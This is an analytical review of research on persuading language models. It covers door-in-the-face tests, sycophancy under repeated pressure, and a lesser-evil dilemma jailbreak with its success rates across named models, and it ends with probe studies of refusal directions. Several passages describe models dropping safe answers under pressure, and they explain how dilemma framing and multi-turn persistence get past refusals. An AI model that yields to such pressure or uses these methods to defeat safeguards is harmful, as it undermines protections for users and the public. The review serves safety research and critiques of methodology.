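Cialdini's group did not test the door-in-the-face technique, which Cialdini had studied with people in 1975. In that field experiment, 16.7% of people agreed to a request when asked directly, and 50.0% agreed after first refusing a larger one. Later reviews found a reliable but much smaller effect. Jordan found that the technique works on some language models and backfires on others.

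The main experiment used 60 small requests and nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each request asked for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which funeral provider treats bereaved families least honestly. A larger version of each request asked the model to rank every provider, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Each model received each small request in four conditions: on its own, after the larger version, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a large request on an unrelated topic. Jordan repeated every combination ten times in fresh conversations.

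| Model | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after the larger request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
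| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance. The other seven are statistically significant, and their signs differ even between models with nearly the same starting rate, such as Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One part of the human effect did appear on every model. Compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after a larger version of the same request than after an unrelated large request, and the difference was significant on seven of the nine. The retreat therefore helped on every model, but on several the earlier refusal lowered compliance by more than the retreat raised it.

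Opus 5's result is harder to interpret because the model often partly granted the larger request. It granted the small request 42.3% of the time after cleanly refusing the larger one, and at least 97% of the time otherwise. With only the clean refusals counted, the gain is still 27 to 34 points, depending on how the requests are weighted, so most of the effect remains.

Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with what they have just said. A model that refused to rank funeral providers because it couldn't do so objectively can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. If it refused because the material would be harmful, the same reason applies to a smaller portion of that material. This explanation is based only on the models' behaviour. The losses don't seem to come from models spotting the tactic, since none of the 5,400 replies to the second request mentioned a tactic,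 though a model may notice one without saying so.

The technique gave no significant gain on requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 requests the true change could be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. Most of the benchmark refusals were for usable material, such as instructions or code, whereas the 60 main requests were only for an opinion. To test whether this mattered, Jordan rewrote 265 of the refused requests as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and models complied with 263 of them every time. These came from the benign and controversial parts of the benchmarks, not the harmful part, so the result can't be applied to dangerous requests. It does show that changing the kind of response requested can have a far larger effect than any influence technique.

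### What a matched control can measure

An ASR rises with extra attempts, and it can also hide a real difference in compliance between two prompts. Suppose a user sent each of Meincke and colleagues' 2026 prompts ten times, with the same independent chance of success on every attempt. The control prompts, at 35.3% per attempt, would work at least once in 98.7% of cases, and the treatment prompts, at 51.3%, in 99.9%, so the ASRs would be almost the same even though the compliance rates differ by 16 points. With a matched control and one attempt per conversation, the difference can come only from chance or from what the researchers changed between the prompts.

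The method depends on a good control, and the 2025 results show how difficult it is to write one. GPT-4o mini complied with the lidocaine request 0.7% of the time when the user simply asked, and 99.9% of the time with the control for liking, which added only a general remark about people and a polite phrase. This supposedly neutral control raised compliance as much as the strongest principle did, which left almost no room for liking to raise it further.

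A control can also discourage compliance. In the 2025 social-proof pair, the treatment prompt stated that 92% of other models had complied, and the control stated that 8% had. The low figure might have reduced compliance with the control, which would account for part of any gain between the two. Measuring that effect would require a third prompt with no figure.

The number of conversations makes these studies look more precise than they are. The 28,000 conversations from 2025 repeat 28 prompts, and the 126,000 from 2026 use seven pairs of prompts with the substance changed. Repetition shows how often a model complies with one wording, but other wordings of the same principle might work better or worse. In Jordan's figures for Opus 5, going from one repetition to ten with 60 requests narrowed the margin of error only from 12.9 points to 8.6, while going from ten requests to 60 with ten repetitions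 narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, which tests how models in hospital scenarios respond to pressure, uses three paraphrases of each kind of pressure to guard against odd wordings.

Matched experiments also cover a narrower range of requests, because those that leave room for a gain in compliance tend to be mild. Even the requests about the six regulated substances are borderline for some models. Jordan sent each of these requests four times to each of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 mini refused five of the six at least three times, but the larger GPT-5.6 sol refused only one that often.

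A gain on borderline requests may not extend to requests that a model firmly refuses. In a smaller test on Haiku 4.5, Jordan tried the door-in-the-face technique on benchmark requests that the model had consistently refused. Compliance stayed near zero and, if anything, fell slightly. An attack-success-rate study with hundreds of dangerous requests is better for testing whether an attack can get through such refusals, though it can't show which part of the prompt was responsible.

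### A matched pair for a moral appeal

None of the seven principles is a harm-reduction or lesser-evil appeal. The prompts vary who is asking, what the user has done for the model, how much time is left, or what other people do. None of these changes gives the model a reason to think that answering would prevent harm, so the 16-point gain is not evidence about whether moral arguments work.

The social-proof pair from 2026 comes closest to a counterfactual-harm appeal, because both of its prompts say that university courses commonly cover the subject, which implies that the information is available elsewhere. Its control drew 57% compliance, while the controls for authority, liking and unity, which use a similar scenario, drew between 19% and 25%. The claim about courses may have raised compliance, but these controls differ in other ways too, and comparing the two social-proof prompts can't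 show the effect of a claim that both contain.

Jordan tested something closer to a moral appeal, using two versions of each of 100 requests that differed only in whether they would benefit other people or just the user. Haiku 4.5 refused the versions that would benefit others 74.8% of the time and the versions that would benefit only the user 76.5% of the time. Of the 88 pairs that could be compared, 56 had identical refusal rates. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of benefiting others runs from a 10.7-point fall in refusals to a 6.8-point rise, so an effect of several points is still possible. The test covered one model, and benefiting other people is a weaker reason than preventing an injury.

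A proper test of a harm-reduction appeal would change only the claim about consequences. For example, a swimmer might ask how to get past a quarry fence. In the treatment, he says that his friends will get in anyway and that a known path is safer than a climb. In the control, he says that his friends have swum there for years and love the place. Both versions mention the friends and the quarry, but only the treatment includes a reason to answer.

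A third version could mention a danger that the answer would not reduce, such as the cold water. If this version raised compliance as much as the treatment did, the model would be reacting to the mention of danger and not to the harm-reduction argument. The same approach works for a lesser-evil appeal, where the treatment describes a greater harm that complying would prevent and the control describes an equally serious harm that complying would not affect.

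The researcher would also have to keep the appeal from changing the request. Someone who argues from harm reduction naturally starts asking for safety advice instead of instructions, and Jordan's rewritten requests show that such a change can remove a refusal by itself. Each claim would need several wordings, and the requests would have to range from mild to grave and include some that the model always refuses.

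Tests of these appeals should count refusals written by the model separately from requests that a filter blocks before the model can answer. In Jordan's initial screening of benchmark prompts, filters accounted for about half of the refusals on Opus 5. If an appeal changed only the number of blocked requests, a combined refusal rate would make it look as though the appeal had persuaded the model.

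## Argument compared with repetition and social pressure

After a refusal, a user can give a reason or simply insist. If insisting works as well as reasoning, a lesser-evil appeal may succeed because of pressure rather than its moral argument. Matched controls like those in the influence experiments can show that a principle raises compliance, but not whether the merits of a reason affect the model's response. The closest tests of this use exam questions and moral dilemmas, so they measure whether models change their answers, not whether they give harmful help.

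### Seven ways of insisting on an answer

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, used a multiple-choice test called DuET-PD to study nine models. It had 650 exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, and 472 safety questions, each with one safe answer among harmful ones. After the model answered, a scripted user spent three turns pushing a wrong answer if the model had been correct, or the right answer if it had been wrong. The researchers asked the question again after each turn, without adding this check to the conversation.

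Every message began by asserting that a particular other option was correct. The message ended there in the repetition condition, while in the other six conditions it continued with an appeal that used one of the techniques on Zeng and colleagues' list. The gap between a technique and repetition therefore measures what the appeal added to the assertion. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the appeals.

The table gives the share of answers that changed after three turns. "Misled" means the model gave up a correct answer, and "corrected" means it replaced a wrong answer with the right one. The closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The seven open models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

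| Technique | Closed, misled | Closed, corrected | Open, misled | Open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 32.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Logical appeal | 40.3% | 85.4% | 73.4% | 83.7% |
| Evidence | 40.9% | 85.8% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| Authority endorsement | 40.2% | 84.2% | 76.0% | 83.4% |
| Expert endorsement | 38.3% | 82.0% | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Positive emotion | 34.1% | 79.6% | 65.8% | 79.5% |
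| Negative emotion | 34.7% | 80.9% | 65.9% | 81.2% |

Logical appeal and evidence each misled the closed models about 8 percentage points more often than repetition did. The rates cover about 1,400 answers per technique, so the standard error of each difference is about 1.8 points and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Evidence misled the open models slightly less often than repetition did, and emotional appeals misled them about ten points less often. Tan and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble processing a complex appeal. An appeal also has little room to do better when bare assertion already overturns three answers in four.

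The other rows make it doubtful that the gain on the closed models was a response to reasons. Citing an authority misled them 8.0 points more often than repetition did, almost the same gain as from a logical argument. Good arguments also had only a small advantage over bad ones. Logical appeal raised the acceptance of right answers by 7.4 points and of wrong answers by 8.1. Acceptance of right answers started at 78%, which left less room to rise, and its odds rose somewhat more (by about 65%, against 42%). Still, some of the arguments for wrong answers cited studies that GPT-4o mini had apparently made up, and the closed models were misled by such arguments more often than by repetition.

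Repetition isn't a neutral baseline either. DuET-PD has no condition in which the user makes an irrelevant remark, so the 32.2% includes any answers that the models would have changed without pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a model's verdict on a moral anecdote for it, then had the user disagree, question the verdict or say something irrelevant. After the irrelevant remark, a half-trained version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, dropped the verdict 46% of the time. The rate is probably lower for fully trained models that have chosen their own answers.

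Huang and Cai also found that pressure without reasons can have a large effect. The released version of Apertus v1 8B dropped its verdict 30 percentage points more often after a contrary opinion with no argument than after the irrelevant remark. The effect varies between models. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to exam questions but only 10.7% of Mistral 7B's.

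### The safety questions

Averaged over all seven techniques and all nine models, models abandoned correct answers on 52.2% of safety questions and 79.3% of exam questions. The safety rate ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o and 24.4% for GPT-4o mini to 94.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the safe option on 72% of questions before the pressure and on 4% after it. GPT-4o also resisted correction, accepting the right answer only 26.3% of the time on the 70 safety questions it had got wrong.

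These safety figures combine all seven techniques, and the comparison of techniques combines safety and exam questions, so neither shows whether argument beat repetition on safety questions. Nearly three-quarters of the correct answers that the two closed models abandoned were on exam questions, so most of the 8-point gain could have come from exam questions.

Changing an answer also differs from producing harmful content. One safety question asks how to open a bank account under a false identity, and the safe option is to see a financial adviser. A model that gives up the safe option endorses bad advice, but only by picking the letter of a harmful answer the researchers have already written. A jailbreak has to get the model to supply the details itself.

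The difference may be large. Chua and colleagues' persuasive prompts got harmful answers from a Llama 3.1 model on 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the benchmark, far below the 94.2% above. But the prompts, the number of turns and possibly the size of the model differed, so the two results can't be used to convert a rate of changed answers into a rate of jailbreaks.

### Endorsement without reasons

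A user can also claim that other people support an answer without explaining why it is right. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether such claims move models towards right answers as much as towards wrong ones. Before each question, they put a note saying that experts, or most respondents, had chosen a particular option. The 1,000 factual questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. The 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS, a dataset of scenarios labelled by moral standards such as justice and duty.

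The nine models ranged from a Llama with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The notes came in three strengths and pointed either towards the labelled answer or away from it. Each model answered every question under 36 combinations of note and system prompt, for 972,000 responses in all. Kim and Flanigan then calculated

A = (share of wrong answers corrected by a helpful note) / (share of correct answers abandoned after a misleading note).

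A model that follows only good advice has a high A, and a model that follows good and bad advice equally often has an A of 1.

With the strongest notes, models corrected 40.2% of their wrong factual answers and abandoned 31.8% of their correct ones. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. A, the ratio of the first rate to the second, averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. These averages differ from the ratios of the average rates because Kim and Flanigan calculated A for each model before averaging. On factual questions, GPT-4o was more than three times as likely to follow a helpful note as a misleading one, but on moral questions it followed 15.3% of helpful notes and 13.1% of misleading ones. Kim and Flanigan call this similar response to helpful and misleading notes directional blindness.

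A serious weakness is that the models' moral answers matched the labels only 50.3% of the time before any note, about what guessing would produce. If a model's answers have no connection to the labels, its "correct" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of the same kind of answer, and the note contradicts the model in both. The two rates would then be about equal even if the model had firm and sensible moral views, so an A near 1 is weak evidence about its judgement.

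Kim and Flanigan also looked at questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed. Their counts imply that the shared answer matched the label only about 51% of the time. That is odd for ETHICS, the source of Huang and Cai's anecdote about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Models that agree with one another but not with the labels may be reacting to the format, for example by favouring one answer letter.

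How often models gave way overall doesn't depend on the labels. A strong note that gave no reasons overturned about 37% of moral answers on average, but the rate varied widely. After misleading notes, it was 10.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13.1% for GPT-4o and 68.2% for GPT-4o mini. According to the paper, every model gave way more often on moral questions than on factual ones, but its table shows the opposite for two small Llama models.

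When the models wrote one or two sentences of reasoning before answering, they abandoned correct moral answers 50.7% of the time, compared with 37.1% without it. GPT-4o mini classified 250 moral explanations that had ended in the answer the note recommended, and judged that the model had built the note into its reasoning in about 82% of them. A model can therefore write a moral argument for the user's position even when its answer changed because of an endorsement rather than that argument. Telling the models to judge independently reduced the rate of abandoned correct answers to 16.3%, but it reduced helpful corrections by about as much.

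### Near and distant moral positions

Both of these studies tested old models. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model first placed itself on a seven-point scale between two options. It then received a reminder of its answer and an argument for a position one to six steps away.

Models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the argument was for a position one or two steps from their own, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more steps away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the recommended position in 157 trials at that distance. The newer models accepted a wider range of positions than the older ones, but resisted positions outside that range more sharply.

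The effect of distance does not seem to arise mainly because arguments for distant positions are worse. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate their arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit to the position. Controlling for these ratings, and for length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. Models can apparently judge such arguments, since *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model rated the quality of moral arguments much as human annotators did.

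The same kind of message therefore moves a model a long way or hardly at all, depending on how far its conclusion is from the model's own view. The experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed, because it had no condition in which someone stated the new position without arguing for it.

### Trolley problems under ten moral framings

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how readily models choose the lesser evil when nobody is asking for forbidden help. They gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from one victim or group to another. The system prompt told the model to answer as an ethics expert, either with no particular philosophy or guided by one of nine, and to choose yes or no. This produced 3,780 decisions.

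Every model pulled the lever in the standard case, with five people on one track and one on the other, and also when there were four people on the second track instead of one. Among visitors to the website the scenarios came from, 73% pulled the lever in the standard case and 68% in the four-person case.

The framing had a large effect on the average over all 27 scenarios. Models pulled the lever 66% of the time when the prompt specified no philosophy, 82% under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and 63% under deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. They pulled it 44% of the time when the prompt put safety first and 37% when it told them to follow the law. With 378 decisions per framing, the three-point drop under deontology could be chance, but the other differences from the 66% rate are too large for that.

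These averages combine scenarios in which pulling the lever means different things, including ones with sentient lobsters, a bribe and a prank, so they aren't rates of sacrificing one person to save several. The prompts forced a choice, and Ding and colleagues switched off safety filters where they could, so a model couldn't refuse or propose an alternative. The comparisons with human opinion also need care, because the paper reports in its text that 82% of the public favour sacrificing themselves to save five others, but its table of votes shows 38%.

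The drop under the legal and safety framings is still relevant to jailbreaks, because a model that refuses a request is following its developer's rules, which is closer to those two framings than to the neutral one. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the philosophy was set in the system prompt, whereas a user who makes a lesser-evil appeal has to move the model away from its developer's rules from a weaker position.

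### What a lesser-evil appeal could add

The trolley results suggest that the moral principle behind the appeal adds little, because models already act on it when someone states the stakes. The appeal could still add a factual claim, that a greater harm depends on the answer. The user may have invented this claim, whereas the model takes the stakes in a trolley problem as given. DuET-PD's closed models gave some weight to invented support.

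If a lesser-evil appeal worked like DuET-PD's arguments, its success rate would be about 8 points higher than that of repeating the same demand three times on the closed models, and no higher on the small open ones. Even on the closed models, repetition misled about four-fifths as often as the best technique did.

The appeal could work better than that, because a true claim about a greater harm can change what the model ought to do, while evidence for a wrong exam answer can't make that answer right. It could also work worse, because models change their safety answers less readily, and Wang and Koch's arguments for distant positions had little effect. Granting a request that the model firmly refuses is probably a distant position, and granting one that it almost accepts is a nearer one. Any gain is therefore likely to be largest on borderline requests.

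## Harmful requests posed as the lesser evil in a dilemma

The most direct published test of a lesser-evil appeal comes from Chua and colleagues, who built their own attack around one and used one of the forty persuasion techniques as a baseline. GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, talked with the target model for up to six turns and presented compliance with a harmful request as the smaller of two harms. The researchers measured the attack success rate over the whole conversation. The target model had to write the harmful content itself, whereas models in the exam-question and trolley experiments only had to pick an option.

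### Two versions with different numbers

Chua and colleagues posted the study in 2025 and have since revised it. The two versions give different figures for the same attacks, so readers need both to judge how solid the results are. The table gives the 2025 figures for the 100 JailbreakBench requests, next to the best result from any of seven rival methods on the same model.

| Target model | Dilemma | Best rival | Name of the rival |
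|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 42% | DRA |
| Vicuna 13B | 54% | 50% | ActorAttack |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 51% | DRA |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 47% | ActorAttack |
| GPT-4 | 36% | 26% | ActorAttack |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 42% | PAIR |
| GLM-4-Plus | 81% | 77% | Jigsaw |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% | 3% | Logical appeal |

ActorAttack and Jigsaw also use several turns, while DRA is a single prompt that disguises the request. The dilemma attack came first on seven of the eight models. With only 100 requests per model, its leads of 4 points on Vicuna and GLM-4-Plus and 10 points on GPT-4 could be due to chance. It led clearly on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

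In the revised version, the attack success rate ranges from 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 87% on GLM-4-Plus, with Llama 3.1 at 70%. Chua and colleagues added an eighth rival attack, and theirs now beats all eight on only four of the eight models. In the abstract for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they still call the success rates "consistently high" across models, but in the current preprint they claim this only for most of the models they tested.

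Some of the rival attacks' figures changed more than that. Between the two versions, the ASR of logical appeal fell from 26% to 3% on Llama 3.1 and from 14% to 0% on GLM-4-Plus, while PAIR's rose from 30% to 63% on GPT-3.5. The dilemma attack had an ASR of 73% on GPT-4o in 2025, but the same kind of dilemma had 46% in the revision's comparison of framings. Changes of 20 points or more on 100 requests are too large to be chance, so the procedure must have changed.

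The scoring is one possible explanation. In 2025, three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, using rules from a 2023 competition on attacking language models. Vague answers didn't count as successes, but answers with warnings did, and a request for code had to produce code. The revision's appendix describes a model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the judge for JailbreakBench. Chua and colleagues found in 2025 that the benchmark's model judge made mistakes. It seems to have counted some vague answers that never did the task as successes, and it tended to miss harmful answers that came with caveats. Replacing people with such a judge could raise the success rate measured for a model that gives vague answers and lower it for one that adds caveats.

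The hand labels may have been generous too. Chua and colleagues give as an example of a success a request to GPT-4o for software that disables antivirus programs. The replies they show describe general techniques but don't include the code the rules required. They shortened some of the printed conversations, so the code may have come later.

GPT-4o's results also depended heavily on the benchmark. In 2025 it scored 95, the highest of four models, on a set of requests from a 2024 competition. That score is an average that gives partial credit, like Chua and colleagues' AdvBench scores. They called the HarmBench results promising for every model except GPT-4o.

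Chua and colleagues also ran the attack again on a sample of the JailbreakBench requests, as a baseline for testing defences. Without any defence, the ASR was 76% on DeepSeek-V3, 72% on GLM-4-Plus, 56% on GPT-4o and 36% on Llama 3.1. The first two are close to the main results, but Llama's is half. If 72% is the true rate, a sample of 25 requests should contain about 18 successes, and this one had nine. The sample doesn't seem to have been unusually hard, because ActorAttack got 36% on it and 31% on the full set. On this run, the dilemma attack had no advantage at all over ActorAttack on Llama. (Chua and colleagues gave the size of the sample as 25 in 2025 and as 50 in the revision, with the same percentages for these attacks.)

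The attack clearly works on several models from 2024, whichever version one uses, but it is far less certain how much better it works than other attacks.

### Four ethical framings

In the revision, Chua and colleagues tested four versions of the dilemma, each based on a theory from moral philosophy. The utilitarian version, which weighs consequences, is the lesser-evil appeal in the strict sense. The deontological version sets one duty against another. Care ethics emphasises responsibility for particular people who depend on us, and virtue ethics focuses on what a person of good character would do.

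If models complied because they had weighed the harms, the utilitarian version should have done best on most of them. It led on Llama 3.1, with 70%, but on GPT-4o it got 46% and the care-ethics version got 61%. The standard error of that 15-point gap is about 7 points, so chance would seldom produce it between two versions chosen in advance. The gap is weaker evidence here because the care-ethics version was the best of four. Each request also had only one scenario, written by a model with its randomness turned up, so an unusually clumsy or fluent scenario could decide the result for that request.

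The gap may not have much to do with moral theory either. Each version has its own wording, and GPT-4o's moral answers are sensitive to wording. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that GPT-4o gives fewer utilitarian answers to the trolley problem than a reasoning model does. He found that GPT-4o's low rate came from safety refusals, which it gave when the question asked for personal advice. When he asked instead whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on the utilitarian answer. A lower success rate for the utilitarian dilemma on GPT-4o might likewise come from a phrase that set off refusals rather than from the model giving less weight to consequences. Telling which would require testing several wordings of each version.

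Still, the results suggest that comparing harms isn't essential to the attack. Three of the four theories don't rank acts by the amount of harm they do, and a care-ethics dilemma can succeed without the claim that compliance minimises total harm. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) also reports high success rates with appeals to moral values other than preventing harm. Models may respond to any respectable moral reason, or to features that all these conversations share.

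### Whether the dilemma caused the compliance

Chua and colleagues claim that their attack exploits the target model's ethical reasoning, but they don't report the control needed to support this, a conversation in which the same attacker pursues the same request over the same number of turns without a dilemma. Their main table also has no column for the plain request, so a reader can't calculate the uplift for any of the eight models.

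The control matters because each extra turn gives the attacker another attempt. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that uses no fixed moral argument and rewrites its prompts in response to the target's replies. It succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, which the paper attributes to gradual steering and the erosion of the target's defences. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5), so the extra attempts alone could account for the entire gain.

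The same calculation applies to the dilemma attack, which has five turns after the dilemma appears. In both versions of the study, logical appeal had a 3% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If that rate came from one attempt per request, five attempts would succeed on up to 1 − 0.97^5, or 14%, of requests. The dilemma attack's success rate in the revision was also 14%. On Claude, a lesser-evil dilemma in six turns may therefore be no more persuasive than an ordinary argument made five times.

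On Llama 3.1, whether the dilemma beats five attempts at logical appeal depends on which version of the study is right. With the revision's 3% for logical appeal, five attempts would again reach at most 14%, far below the dilemma's 70%. With the 26% from 2025, they could reach 78%, above the dilemma's 72%. These are upper limits because some requests are much harder than others. But with the baseline changing from 26% to 3% between versions, we can't draw a firm conclusion about what the dilemma adds.

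The comparison with PAIR partly tests whether the dilemma attack wins only by making more attempts, because Chua and colleagues allowed PAIR five rewrites per request. In 2025 the dilemma attack still beat PAIR on all eight models, by 13 to 61 points, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. But each PAIR rewrite starts a new conversation, whereas the dilemma attack builds on the target's earlier replies. ActorAttack also uses a continuing conversation, and in 2025 it was level with the dilemma attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but 71 points behind on DeepSeek-V3. But it also differs from the dilemma attack in its prompts and in how it chooses the next step. *MT-JailBench* (2026) argues that one multi-turn attack may beat another because of better prompts, a better policy for choosing the next move or a larger budget, and that comparisons of complete attacks can't separate these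 causes.

Chua and colleagues also took 30 requests on which the attack had failed against GPT-4o and extended the conversations to as many as ten rounds. Some of the requests then succeeded, mostly in the earlier extra rounds. The dilemma stayed the same, so persistence alone helped, up to a point.

Each target model first had to say whether it would choose the harmful act or the greater harm. Models often chose the harmful act, but sometimes chose the other option even though it seemed to cost more lives, which a model that weighed harms consistently would not do. Models that rejected the harmful act at first often complied in later turns. If the lesser-evil argument caused the jailbreaks, one would expect success to depend heavily on whether the model accepted it. Chua and colleagues plot the successes for each starting choice, but a model's choice may also reflect how bad the request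 is, so even a large difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret.

The dilemma's fictional setting could also have raised compliance without any moral argument, since fictional framing works on some models by itself. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, hand-written role plays jailbroke Claude 2 in about one attempt in ten, while the persuasive arguments never did.

The other is the choice of attacker, GLM-4-Plus, which wrote the follow-up messages and was also the most vulnerable target in the revision, at 87%. It may find its own style of argument convincing, in which case its result is weak evidence of how it would respond to a person. A simpler explanation is that its safety training was weak. Chua and colleagues chose it partly because better-protected models sometimes refused to act as the attacker, and in 2025 two rival attacks using different methods also scored 62% and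 77% against it. Using a second attacker would show whether the ranking of the targets holds.

The best evidence that the argument matters comes from the attack's failures. Chua and colleagues found that it struggled with acts that almost everyone condemns, such as the sexual exploitation of children, because no scenario could make them look like the lesser evil. This suggests that the target models respond to how plausible the trade-off is, but we would expect the same result if they didn't, because developers train models to refuse these requests most firmly, whatever the framing. A researcher could test the two explanations by keeping the request and the number of turns the same and varying only the plausibility of the trade-off.

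### Models that reason before answering

In 2025 Chua and colleagues argued that better reasoning might make a model more vulnerable, because the ability to follow a moral argument also makes it possible to be persuaded by one. They cited the attack's high success rates on newer models and its 75% success rate on DeepSeek-R1 in a separate test.

The revision's appendix has a better test because it includes the plain request. The table adds the dilemma attack to the StrongREJECT results given earlier for three reasoning models.

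| Target model | Plain request | Logical appeal | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 6% | 6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 23% | 46% |

The dilemma raises the success rate over the plain request by 6 points for Kimi, 26 for DeepSeek-R1 and 43 for Qwen3. The last two gains are large, but the plain request had one attempt and the dilemma had several. Five independent plain attempts would succeed on between 6% and 27% of the requests to DeepSeek-R1, depending on whether the same few requests succeed every time. At the top of that range, the dilemma would be only about 5 points better than asking repeatedly. For Qwen3 the top of the range is 14%, so the dilemma must have helped beyond allowing extra attempts.

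These figures don't support the claim that reasoning ability creates the weakness. The three models all reason at length, yet their rates range from 6% to 46%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, complied with 70% of JailbreakBench requests, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 75% to 32% could come from the updated model, different requests or a different judge. A proper test would compare the same model with its reasoning switched on and off.

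### What the researchers saw inside two small models

Chua and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the target models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose internals anyone can inspect. Each model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through 32 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of 4,096 numbers that the next layer uses.

A linear probe tests whether someone can read a given property off these numbers. The researcher collects activations from prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and fits the formula

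P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The formula multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If it classifies new prompts correctly, the activations at that layer contain information about harmfulness, or about something that goes along with it. The probe is a separate program, and the model itself may never use that information.

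Researchers find a refusal direction by subtraction. They average the activations for harmful requests, average those for harmless requests, and take the difference:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

A prompt's projection on r, the refusal direction, measures how far its activation lies in that direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 256 requests of each type to compute a candidate for r at each combination of 16 layers and seven token positions, then applies a selection rule to choose one of the 112 candidates.

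The refusal direction's name is justified by causal evidence that it controls refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues on 13 open-weight chat models. When they added the direction to the models' activations, the models refused harmless requests, and when they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful ones and kept their general abilities.

Chua and colleagues trained probes at each layer and compared plain harmful requests with dilemma prompts. They concluded that the early layers detect the harm in a dilemma, although refusal-related activity is still low there. For Mistral, they also marked the layers where the probe's results differ most between dilemmas and plain harmful requests. In the later layers, the refusal signal grew as the conversation went on, after the model had already given its first compliant replies. In their account,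 the model detects the harm but doesn't turn this into a refusal in time. Accordingly, the training method they propose reads the harm signal at layer 12 and changes layers 16 to 31.

Other work makes it plausible that a prompt can suppress refusal while the model still recognises the harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different token positions, and that pushing activations along a refusal direction doesn't necessarily change a model's judgement of whether a request is harmful. A weak refusal signal therefore doesn't mean that the model missed the harm. *HARC* (2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. The paper's hypothesis is that this divergence lets some jailbreaks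 suppress refusal late in the network while the harm signal remains.

The early detection of harm is the least certain part. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of a harm probe rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in the later ones, so the early layers carried less information about harm. Even an accurate probe may not be detecting harm itself. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on four sets of harmful prompts and then on cleaned versions that kept the form of the prompts but removed the harm. In one set of tests, accuracy fell from at least 99% on the originals to between 18% and 37% on the cleaned versions, because the probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words.

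This mistake is easy to make with dilemma prompts, because they describe both a harmful act and a catastrophe that the act would prevent. A probe that fires on an early layer may be detecting words about deaths and disasters, which would be there even if the requested act were harmless. Chua and colleagues' comparison set of harmless dilemmas helps rule out the possibility that the probe simply recognises dilemmas. It would also rule out the possibility that the probe is detecting the catastrophe, but only if the harmless dilemmas had equally terrible stakes.

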